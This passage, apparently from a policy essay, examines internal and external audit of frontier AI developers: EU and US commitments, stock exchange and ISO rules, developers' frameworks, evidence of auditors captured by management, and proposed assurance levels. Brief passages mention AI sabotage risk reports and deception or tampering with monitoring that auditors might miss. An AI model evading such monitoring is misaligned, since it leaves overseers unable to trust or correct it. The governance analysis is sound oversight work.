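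In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, the second line, which supports and monitors risk management, must not also be responsible for the activities that create the risk. The code has no equally definite safeguard for the assurance provider. It requires assurance to the board, or to another suitable independent body, on whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk are adequate. It does not specify how often this must happen, what a report must contain, who approves the audit plan, or who hires, pays and dismisses the chief audit executive. Following the IIA's Standards would fill most of these gaps, but the code does not require it. A company might therefore satisfy Commitment 8 with one memo a year to the directors from an audit head whom the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss.

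The rest of the commitment is also useful to auditors. Management has to give everyone with a risk responsibility enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management bodies have to oversee that allocation. Computing power is an unusual item in a governance rule, but an auditor who doubts a test result may need a lot of it to rerun the test. Signatories also have to promote a healthy risk culture. The commitment lists signs of such a culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess risks.

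The chapter also requires signatories to review, at least once every 12 months, whether their safety framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must send the result to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models. Internal auditors would be well placed to do this review, but the chapter does not require reviewers to come from outside the teams that wrote or applied the framework, so those teams may end up certifying their own compliance.

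Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign.

Enforcement began a year after the rules took effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it riskier to sign the code and ignore it. They do not make internal audit compulsory, because the Commission enforces the Act, and providers may show that they comply with it by means other than the code. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents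 and keep the models secure, but it does not require an internal auditor to check any of this.

The main practical effect may be to inform the regulator. A signatory's framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and the AI Office receives the full text. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could therefore know about an internal audit function that a developer has never mentioned in public.

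### The White House Accord

The American counterpart, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is much shorter and has no statutory basis. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It covers Meta, which did not sign the EU code, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which did.

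The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits" in an accord that The Western Journal reproduces in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The first layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

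Three of the layers have a clear place in the three lines model. Research and product teams would run most of the controls, external auditors are external assurance providers in both schemes, and the committee does the board's job. The internal team is harder to classify. Its task is to check whether other people's controls are "operating as intended", which internal auditors do, but so do compliance and security departments, all year round. The Accord has no separate layer for such departments. Whether the team counts as internal audit or as one of these departments depends on whether it is independent of management.

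The Accord's signatories promised an "independent external auditor", "independent assessments" and an "independent committee" of the board, but promised only to "empower" the internal team. The omission of "independent" may well be deliberate, although one-page political documents are not always carefully drafted. A company could give the job to a team under its head of research without breaking any of the Accord's terms. It might not even need to create a team, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams.

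Some evidence supports the opposite reading. The board committee is supposed to hear from the teams that operate the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The internal auditors can only be the members of the internal team, so the signatories apparently regard them as auditors whose reports reach directors. This gives the team part of a functional reporting line. The Accord still leaves open whether the reports go straight to the committee or through the chief executive, whether the directors ever meet the team alone, and who decides on its budget and its leader. Without rules on these matters, management could easily shape the reports that the committee receives under the auditors' name.

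The internal team also has to ensure "that any issues are remediated". Commentators disagree about what this involves. Crowell & Moring say the team's job is to make sure controls work properly "and to fix any issues", which would make it responsible for repairs. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says the team checks whether others are fixing the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* takes a position between these two, saying the team ensures that someone addresses each problem it finds.

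Suppose the audit team finds that a filter for dangerous biological questions misses requests in certain languages. If the team writes the patch itself, it will have to judge its own work at the next audit. Under the IIA's Standards, management would make the repair and the auditors would only retest it.

Mondaq's reading fits the text best. The signatories use almost the same words for the board committee, which must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", and nobody expects directors to make technical repairs themselves. Both times, the phrase probably means following up until somebody has solved the problem. A company can still choose the looser reading and let the people who found a fault repair it, which many engineers would find natural. The team's charter could remove the ambiguity by leaving all repairs to the first line.

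Outsiders will have trouble finding out which reading a company has chosen. Mondaq notes that the Accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and PYMNTS adds that companies need not publish their audit results. Complaints have mostly been about the external layer. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), for example, calls for rules for outside auditors. The internal team has received less attention, though the Accord leaves at least as much about it undecided.

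### What the signatories have agreed since

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House listed Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the last of these in place of xAI. The timetable was as follows:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
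|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The audit teams are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to check, which is an odd order from an auditor's point of view. The new teams could sensibly spend January helping to write the standards, but they would then start their first audits by applying criteria they had helped draft. A short delay may not matter much, and the auditors could begin with commitments the companies already have, such as their safety frameworks.

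The White House's description of the internal team's job has also changed. In September, the team was to make sure that controls, monitoring and detection worked. In December, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is a control, while auditing means checking that the monitoring works. The December statement is a summary, so it would be wrong to read too much into one verb. But companies with a few weeks to form a team are likely to follow the most recent description, and a monitoring team belongs in the second line.

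The companies' weakest commitment concerns the board committee, which they will only "aim" to have meet. Until it does, an internal team formed in December may have only management to report to. The published milestones do not cover who appoints the team's head, who sets its budget or whether it may meet the directors privately.

Some signatories had started on outside checks before the Accord. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation and oversight. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, would place "embedded evaluators" inside developers, with access similar to an employee's. They would see how a model is trained, how the company decides to release it, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The evaluators would have similar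 access to internal auditors, but they would work for another firm, and the developer would remain responsible for the safety of its models. Under corporate governance definitions, this is external assurance, unless a developer's board hires them as its internal audit function.

### What stock exchanges require

A developer that sells shares to the public may have to set up internal audit under stock exchange rules that are not specific to AI. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may outsource the work, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must oversee the function's performance and meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time. A newly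 listed company has one year to comply.

Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in early 2013 but withdrew it a few months later after companies objected, largely because of the cost to smaller firms. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are all listed on Nasdaq, so the New York rule doesn't apply to them. They have internal auditors anyway, as very large companies almost always do. The choice of exchange matters more for a young developer that is going public, because New York sets a deadline for having internal audit in place, while Nasdaq leaves the decision to the board.

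Neither exchange requires anyone to audit the safety of AI models. The New York rule refers to risk management in general, which could include testing for dangerous capabilities, but the auditors and the audit committee choose what to examine. They usually start with financial reporting, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess the company's controls over it every year, and internal auditors often do much of the testing. At a newly listed AI developer, two or three auditors could spend most of their first year checking that the company records its subscription revenue correctly.

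A mention of an "internal audit function" in a prospectus or annual report is weak evidence about AI safety, because it doesn't show whether the annual audit plan includes capability tests, model security or release decisions, or whether anyone on the audit team could understand the records. Companies commonly publish their audit committee's charter but rarely the internal auditors' plan, which would show what the audits cover.

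### ISO/IEC 42001

The term "internal audit" also appears in ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI. Amazon Web Services was certified under the standard in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. To be certified, a company must carry out internal audits at planned intervals. A customer might reasonably conclude from this requirement that a certified developer has an internal audit function.

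The clause requires less than that. The audits must establish whether the management system meets the company's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether the company has put it into practice. The company must plan an audit programme, define criteria and scope for each audit, and choose auditors who can be objective and impartial. The results go to the "relevant managers" and then feed into a periodic review by top management, the people who direct and control the company.

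A company can meet all of these requirements without a chief audit executive, a permanent audit team or a report to non-executive directors. As long as she does not audit her own work, an engineer from another department could do the audit for two weeks a year and present the results to the head of the department she examined. This can be a good way to find faults, but it does not solve the board's problem, because management still decides what the directors hear.

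The audit also has a narrower subject. If the company's procedure is to test each model for hacking ability before release, the auditor checks that the procedure exists, that staff follow it and that they keep records. She could find that everything conforms even if the test is too easy to reveal anything. An outside certification body also reviews the management system, including the internal audit programme, so the requirement has more force than a promise in a policy document. However, the certificate doesn't cover the safety of any particular model.

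### American state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their internal governance practices for implementing the framework, but they can choose those practices. A developer that included internal audit would risk a penalty if it did not do what it had described.

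The same law creates a route to the board that partly overlaps with one of Schuett's three benefits. A large developer must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors should therefore learn of a complaint even if a manager would rather they didn't. The law does not require the investigator to be independent of management, but an internal audit team would be an obvious candidate.

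Other legislation puts more weight on audits. Crowell & Moring mention safety audits in Illinois and a process for validating AI auditors that California adopted in October 2026. They also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that combines internal risk management and corporate governance with independent third-party evaluation. Such a bill could turn the Accord's layers into legal duties, and the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

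### What developers disclose

Among the large developers, Microsoft has made the clearest public link between internal audit and dangerous AI capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is subject to the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. The board's audit committee oversees the internal auditors, so they already have a reporting line that bypasses the executives in charge of AI. Microsoft does not say in the framework how often the auditors examine it or what they test. The framework shows that internal auditors may review frontier AI, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

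The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a different structure. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. OpenAI's management can accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The directors on that committee have real authority, but the advisory group's members work for management. In the three lines model, the advisory group belongs in the second line.

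The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the central role to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could report breaches of the policy to this officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. The company appointed Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, to the post. He had technical knowledge and authority, but he also helped to lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain. Under the arrangement that the EU code treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors systemic risk cannot also lead such research. Anthropic also planned to have a third party review its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year, which covers some of what an internal auditor would do.

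Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 assigned internal councils, such as one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, to review plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month left decisions on high-risk models to a leadership team. Both parent companies have internal auditors who deal with the board's audit committee, but the frameworks assign decisions about models to other bodies. This is consistent with Schuett's observation that audit teams at big technology companies often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

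G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee its most capable models. Its members include the chief responsible AI officer and the general counsel. Both are company officers, so a report to this board stays within management, despite its name.

Independent raters have begun to score developers' audit arrangements. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, rates developers' risk management and gives credit both for an internal audit function involved in AI governance and for the use of external auditors. In July 2025, its overall scores were 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Audit is only a small part of these scores, so they are a poor measure of internal audit in particular.

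The raters also work from what companies publish, which gives developers a reason to disclose more. But a company may get a low mark for internal audit either because it has no auditors who look at its models or because it hasn't disclosed that it does. Schuett's 2024 finding that three leading developers seemed to lack an internal audit function has the same limitation, as he acknowledged. A developer could easily resolve this uncertainty by publishing its internal audit charter and naming the board committee that approves the audit plan, without revealing any audit findings.

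## The case that management captures internal audit

If a developer published its internal audit charter, outsiders could see who appoints the chief audit executive and who approves the audit plan, but not whether the auditors were independent in practice. Auditors work every day among the managers they audit and meet the directors a few times a year. Sceptics argue that auditors in this position often end up serving those managers, regardless of the formal reporting line. This is usually called capture. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, and a captured auditor may sincerely consider herself independent.

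Much of the research on internal audit assumed that it oversees management, so this research does little to rebut the suspicion that management captures internal audit. *New Perspectives in Internal Audit Research* (Roussy and Perron, 2018) reviewed 91 academic articles from 2005 to mid-2017. The early ones started from that assumption, and only 13 of the 91 dealt with how internal auditors actually work.

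### How managers gain influence over auditors

Pay is the most obvious way for management to capture internal audit. An executive who sets the chief audit executive's pay can punish an unwelcome report without mentioning it. If part of the pay is a bonus that depends on company results, a finding that delays a product also shrinks the auditor's bonus, so nobody has to apply pressure. Experiments that Roussy and Perron summarise suggest that such bonuses bias auditors. The audit committee can solve most of the problem by setting the pay itself and making it a fixed amount, at least where the auditors own no shares.

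Board control over dismissal stops a chief executive from firing an auditor over a critical report, but not from pushing her to resign. The executive can leave her out of meetings, turn down her requests for staff and tell colleagues that she is difficult until she leaves. The board does not vote on resignations. Directors can ask for her reasons, but she may be reluctant to give them if she needs a reference from the same executive.

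The hope of promotion can influence auditors as much as the fear of dismissal. Anderson and colleagues (2012), in a survey covered by the review, found that some companies treat internal audit as a career and others as a training ground for future managers. At the second kind of company, an auditor who hopes to work for the head of research next year has a reason to go easy on him now. Some chief audit executives also take the post only briefly to gain exposure, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks, and potential rewards, of rotating chief audit executives* (2018). Christ and colleagues (2015) linked rotating auditors into management to poorer financial reporting.

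The usual reply is a cooling-off period. Gomez and colleagues propose one for people who join the audit team from research or safety, but it doesn't address the job an auditor hopes to get afterwards. A developer could also bar auditors from joining a department for two years after auditing it, but this would hurt recruitment. Trotman and Duncan (2017), also in the review, argue that the training-ground model helps to attract good candidates. At an AI developer, many of the people who understand the models well enough to audit them probably want to go back to building them. A strict ban could leave the team with career auditors who know little about AI.

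Executives can also withhold the money and information an audit team needs. Christopher, Sarens and Leung (2009) surveyed chief audit executives and found that threats to independence included having the chief executive or chief financial officer approve the audit budget. Having the board approve it removes that threat, but managers still control auditors' daily access to interviews and data. The board would hear if managers refused a request outright, but a two-week delay just before a launch rarely looks like a refusal.

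Extra work can limit what internal auditors are able to audit, just as a budget cut can. ICAS's *Three lines of defence model*, guidance from a Scottish accountancy body, lists tasks that management may ask internal auditors to take on even though they belong in the first or second line. These include signing off new projects and managing whistleblowing arrangements. The whistleblowing task is close to a job that Schuett wants auditors at AI developers to do. An auditor who has signed off a model release cannot later judge impartially how the company decided on it. A third party can audit the tasks that internal auditors have run, which protects the individual report, but the internal auditors still can't audit those tasks themselves.

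Even a thorough audit's findings can be weakened when auditors and managers negotiate the draft report. In the case of the ten discarded test runs, auditors might first write that staff broke the protocol and that the model exceeds the threshold. After a week of meetings, they might write instead that the criteria for excluding runs need clearer documentation. Both statements are true, but only the first would make a director ask about the release. Roussy and Perron found only two articles on how auditors and managers negotiate a report. They found none on the planning of audits, and suspect that the two sides may already bargain over objectives and criteria at that stage.

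Printing both sides' positions in the report helps only if the auditors haven't already given in to managers. An audit committee could also ask for the draft written before managers saw it, with a list of later changes. This takes little effort, but it is only a partial remedy because auditors might respond by softening their first drafts.

The chief audit executive then decides what the directors hear. She reviews her team's findings, rates their severity and condenses a year of audits into a few pages. *When an Audit Leader Changes Your Findings*, an article in the IIA's own magazine, Internal Auditor, gives several reasons for changing a finding that are unrelated to its accuracy. For example, an audit manager may want to avoid the attention that a critical report attracts, or may be using the report in internal politics. A private meeting between the board and the chief audit executive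 doesn't protect against this, because the board would be meeting with the person who softened the finding. Directors would have to talk to the auditors who did the fieldwork, or occasionally read their working papers.

### What auditors have told researchers

For *Internal auditors' roles*, Roussy (2013) conducted 42 in-depth interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. The auditors played two main roles, protector and helper. As protectors, they acted as a shield and kept secrets. As helpers, they gave guidance and supported the organisation's performance. They did not typically act as the watchdogs that regulators expect. Roussy (2015) examined how internal auditors cope with conflicts at each stage of an audit. She found that audit committee members had little power over the auditors compared with top managers, and that the auditors had a "gray" idea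 of independence in practice.

These interviews are more credible because auditors have no obvious motive to tell a researcher that they keep their managers' secrets. But an auditor can advise managers all year and keep their confidences without being captured, as long as she still reports serious problems to the board. The interviews also come from public agencies in one Canadian province, which are very different from AI developers, so the findings may not apply to them.

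In a more worrying study, *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) looked for impression management in the annual reports that chief audit executives (CAEs) make to their audit committees. Impression management means selecting and wording information to control how others see you. They interviewed CAEs and experienced internal auditors, and analysed confidential guidance and accountability documents from one organisation. They found several impression management techniques, which improved the image of the internal auditors and, more importantly, of the management team. They write, "Rather than monitoring managers, the CAEs team up with them."

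The proposal for AI developers depends on this same channel, an annual report that is supposed to reach the directors without passing through executives. In this case, the auditors themselves framed their reporting much as management would have. The documents come from a single organisation, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A flattering report is also weaker evidence of capture than a hidden danger would be.

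These studies are less independent of each other than they look. Roussy wrote or co-wrote all three, as well as the review that summarises them, and the 2013 and 2015 articles both rest on interviews with auditors in Quebec's public sector. The review also mentions an experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues (2012) in which internal auditors judged control weaknesses less leniently than external auditors did. Outsiders are not necessarily franker with directors, either. *Communication of the external auditor with the audit committee* (2018) draws on interviews with 53 people involved with the audit committees of 22 large French companies, and reports that external auditors practise impression management too.

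Surveys give a better idea of how often executives lean on auditors. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 North American chief audit executives, interviewed heads of audit around the world and ran focus groups. The IIA's research foundation sponsored the work, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings*. The exact shares appear in Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*:

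| Direction that chief audit executives had received at least once | Share |
|---|---|
| Omit or modify an important audit finding | 54.7% |
| Do no audit work in high-risk areas | 49.0% |
| Work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone | 31.5% |

The pressure ranged from cuts in staff and budget to threats of dismissal or physical harm. The motive was not always selfish. In slides on the research, Miller defines political pressure to include leaders' attempts to manipulate an audit to protect the organisation.

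The 55% figure counts heads of audit who received such an order at least once, possibly over a long career. If the chance of receiving one were 7.7% in any given year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 55%. Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, told the Journal of Accountancy that he would not want to suggest such pressure was commonplace. Even 7.7% a year would be high, though, for a company where the finding might concern a dangerous capability. The survey measured orders, which some auditors presumably refused, so it could overstate capture. It could just as well understate capture, because executives don't need to give an order to an auditor who already knows what they want.

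Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* draws on the profession's 2015 global survey, which was larger and produced lower numbers. CFO reports that 23% of more than 14,500 respondents in 166 countries said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34%, which counts everyone who declined to answer as a yes. Excluding them gives 26%. This may be lower than the North American figure simply because the global survey included ordinary auditors, and an executive with a complaint would normally go to the head of the team.

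### Criticism of the three lines model

Some critics argue that the three lines model itself makes companies less safe. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the model in *Changing banking for good* (2013). In a paragraph quoted by the consultancy Rhizome (2019), the Commission noted that many banks had adopted the model with active encouragement from regulators, and found that it appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It also found that responsibilities were blurred, accountability was diluted, and risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff.

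Schuett wants developers to assign roles carefully so that no team leaves a risk to another. The Commission's finding suggests that the three lines can have the opposite effect. The Bank of England's *Response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the Commission on the danger to accountability: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". Britain responded with a regime that assigns each key responsibility in a bank to a named senior person. The EU code's allocation of four responsibilities is a milder version of the same idea.

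Naming people makes it harder for executives to disown a failure, but it doesn't settle who does what lower down. In interviews reported by Enterprise Risk (2020), a risk management magazine, some people said the first line did not think of itself as the first line, and several called the framework fluid or messy. Ten years after the Commission's report, *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, still listed disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties the model had contributed to.

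The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' professional body, drew a different lesson than the Commission did. It agreed that blurred accountability and poor controls had been a major threat to the banks, and welcomed the report as support for giving internal audit a central role in reform. Giving auditors more status addresses the complaint that they lacked it, but not the complaint about false security, and it might make that problem worse.

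Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, examine why banks that had adopted the model still suffered scandals and heavy losses. They point to the first line, where banks paid traders for revenue but also expected them to control the risks of earning it, and to two weaknesses in the second line. Risk departments usually report formally to the board but deal with senior management day to day, and can gradually adopt the views of the people they check. They also tend to have less pay and experience than those people. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control repeatedly inquired about irregularities in his trades, but he lied and nobody challenged him forcefully enough.

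An AI developer with a weak second line would have the same trouble, as in the example of the discarded runs. Internal auditors could usefully tell the board that the risk department is too weak, but they could not strengthen it themselves. That would require better pay, more senior staff and support from the company's leaders.

The fourth weakness Arndorfer and Minto identify is in internal audit itself. If auditors misjudge where the danger is, they audit the wrong things. If they audit the right things but report too late, the board is not much better off than if management had suppressed the findings. At UBS, auditors reviewed the desk that traded American mortgage derivatives and found control weaknesses, but they took months to validate and finalise the report, and the delay proved critical.

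Their remedy is a fourth line made up of external auditors and bank supervisors, who would share information closely with the internal auditors. They warn that more information is not good in itself, and that badly designed disclosure rules could make the people involved behave worse. A more basic difficulty is that outsiders reduce the board's dependence on management only if management hasn't won them over too. British banks already had external auditors and supervisors before the crisis, and the Commission faulted the auditors as well, some of them as "cheerleaders" for questionable reporting, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* (2013).

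Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon (2016) objected that the model neglected the people at the top, and proposed five lines of assurance that would give the chief executive and the board larger roles. The IIA partly answered this in 2020 by bringing the board into the model, but that change does not make directors ask better questions.

Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, raise the most general objection. They describe the model's effectiveness as untested, note that there is little external validation of firms' controls, and ask whether the model provides a false sense of security. The standard reply is that internal audit has an external quality review every five years, but this seems to be the weakest of the replies. A reviewer can check whether internal audit follows the Standards, but may find no trace of a finding that someone dropped in conversation. Roussy and Perron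 found no studies of whether the IIA's quality requirements affect the quality of internal audit. If a developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days, about 16 releases could pass between reviews.

A rough calculation shows how a captured auditor can falsely reassure directors. Suppose that directors think there is a 20% chance that a safety process is seriously flawed. An honest auditor would report 80% of such flaws and raise a false alarm about 10% of sound processes. After a clean report from her, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. Now suppose that management gets the auditor to omit half of the real flaws she finds. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then about 14%, so the report is still somewhat informative. But directors who believe she is honest may act as if the chance were 5%. If they approve a release that they would have stopped at 14%, the company is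 worse off than it would have been with no audit, because they would also have stopped the release at 20%.

So the objection depends on how boards read audit reports, and the little evidence on this isn't encouraging. In case studies of four Belgian companies, Sarens and colleagues (2009), whose work the review includes, found that audit committees used internal audit as a source of "comfort" about controls. To avoid false comfort, an audit committee could ask at every meeting what the auditors couldn't examine and which findings had changed since the first draft.

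*Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, defends the model by arguing that many financial firms adopt it half-heartedly and get poor results. The argument has some merit, since a bank that gives its risk officers no status has not really tried the model. But a company under commercial pressure has obvious reasons to adopt it half-heartedly, so anyone defending a design that works only with full commitment needs to explain where that commitment will come from. AI developers that form an audit team to meet a political deadline are unlikely to have it.

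### Founders and equity

The fix for pay is harder to apply at an AI developer because many employees hold shares or options that can be worth more than years of salary. Chen and colleagues (2017), in a survey covered by Roussy and Perron, found that external auditors relied less on internal auditors with incentive pay, especially when it came in stock or options. If an auditor owned $2 million of her employer's shares, reporting a finding that delayed a release and lowered the company's value by 5% would cost her $100,000. Colleagues with shares would also lose 5% of the value of their holdings, and they would know who had reported the finding.

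The board could pay auditors only in cash, but it would then have to compete for technical staff with research teams that offer equity. A recruit from one of those teams may already own a large stake in the company, which she may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. She could also lose any unvested shares if she resigned or the company dismissed her.

A founder's power weakens the protection the whole scheme relies on, the board's control over the chief audit executive's job. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who side with an auditor against him. A founder may not need the votes, as Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 showed. An auditor at such a company might reasonably doubt that the directors could protect her. A rule that only the board may remove her would still help in a dispute with, for example, the head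 of a product team, but it would help least in a dispute with the founder.

Loyalty to the company's mission may matter as much as money. Some people at AI developers believe their company is more careful than its rivals. An auditor who shares this belief could conclude that a damaging finding would only help a more reckless competitor, and soften it with a clear conscience. She would be a protector in Roussy's sense, and neither cash pay nor a cooling-off period would change that. Hiring some auditors from outside the AI industry might help, although they would need help to understand the work.

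Skilled technical staff at AI developers can usually find another job quickly, so a threat of dismissal should frighten them less than staff at the organisations in these studies, at least if they don't have much unvested equity to lose. Directors also have sources other than the auditors. An engineer whose warning the auditors had weakened could use the anonymous reporting route that California's law requires, and the audit committee could then ask the auditors why their report did not include the full warning.

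## The case for relying on outside auditors instead

Managers have less influence over an auditor who has no job, bonus or shares at their company. On this reasoning, boards and the public should get their assurance mainly from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make this case in the most detail in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want independent organisations to check developers' safety and security claims against non-public evidence and publish their conclusions. They discuss internal audit teams only in a footnote, where they write that these teams have some independence from product teams but on their own are "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance".

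The footnote is more convincing to customers, insurers and governments than to a board, because they have little reason to trust a report by a developer's own employees. A board can hire and dismiss its internal auditors and read their working papers. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for outside audits.

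Brundage and colleagues' main argument is that a developer has an incentive to release its model quickly, but also has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. People in close-knit teams may keep their doubts to themselves, while an outsider has less reason to. Outsiders who work with several developers can also compare them, which no internal auditor can do. As evidence, Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found problems the developers then fixed. Those institutes don't depend on developers for income, however, so private auditors may not do as well.

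### What outsiders would audit, and how thoroughly

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate audit of one product can still be misleading. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. It might also loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave.

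An audit report is hard to interpret without knowing how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
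| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
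| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper calls the cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but says that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

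In the invented case of the ten discarded test runs, an AAL-1 auditor would run her own hacking tests. If the model scored higher than the company reported, she might ask why, but she would largely have to accept the company's account of the exclusions. An AAL-2 auditor would read samples of the logs and repeat some of the company's tests, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits at that level to catch cherry-picked results. An outsider would therefore need at least an AAL-2 audit to do what internal auditors do in ordinary fieldwork. Such an audit takes months, and the developer might launch its next major model before the report is ready.

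*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which an outside reviewer assesses only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Schuett co-wrote the paper, so the two camps are less opposed than they may look.

The reviewer can work from the framework as written or turn it into a list of controls and check each one. For example, a promise to test models for hacking ability before release might become separate checks that somebody ran the test, that the result reached the right executive, and that the safeguards were in place on launch day. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management, but reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused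 by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

One paper on third-party reviews describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and similar documents at a time that suits the company. The company then announces that the review took place, but delays nothing as a result. In the comprehensive version, the accountants bring in technical experts, use interviews, records and technical evidence, and repeat the review every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both count as third-party reviews, but a board would learn almost nothing from the minimalist one that it could not learn by asking for the documents.

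### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, is a good test of what an outsider can verify. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence: existing internal documents (some unredacted), written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could also draw on its own earlier measurements of how well Claude models handle long software tasks.

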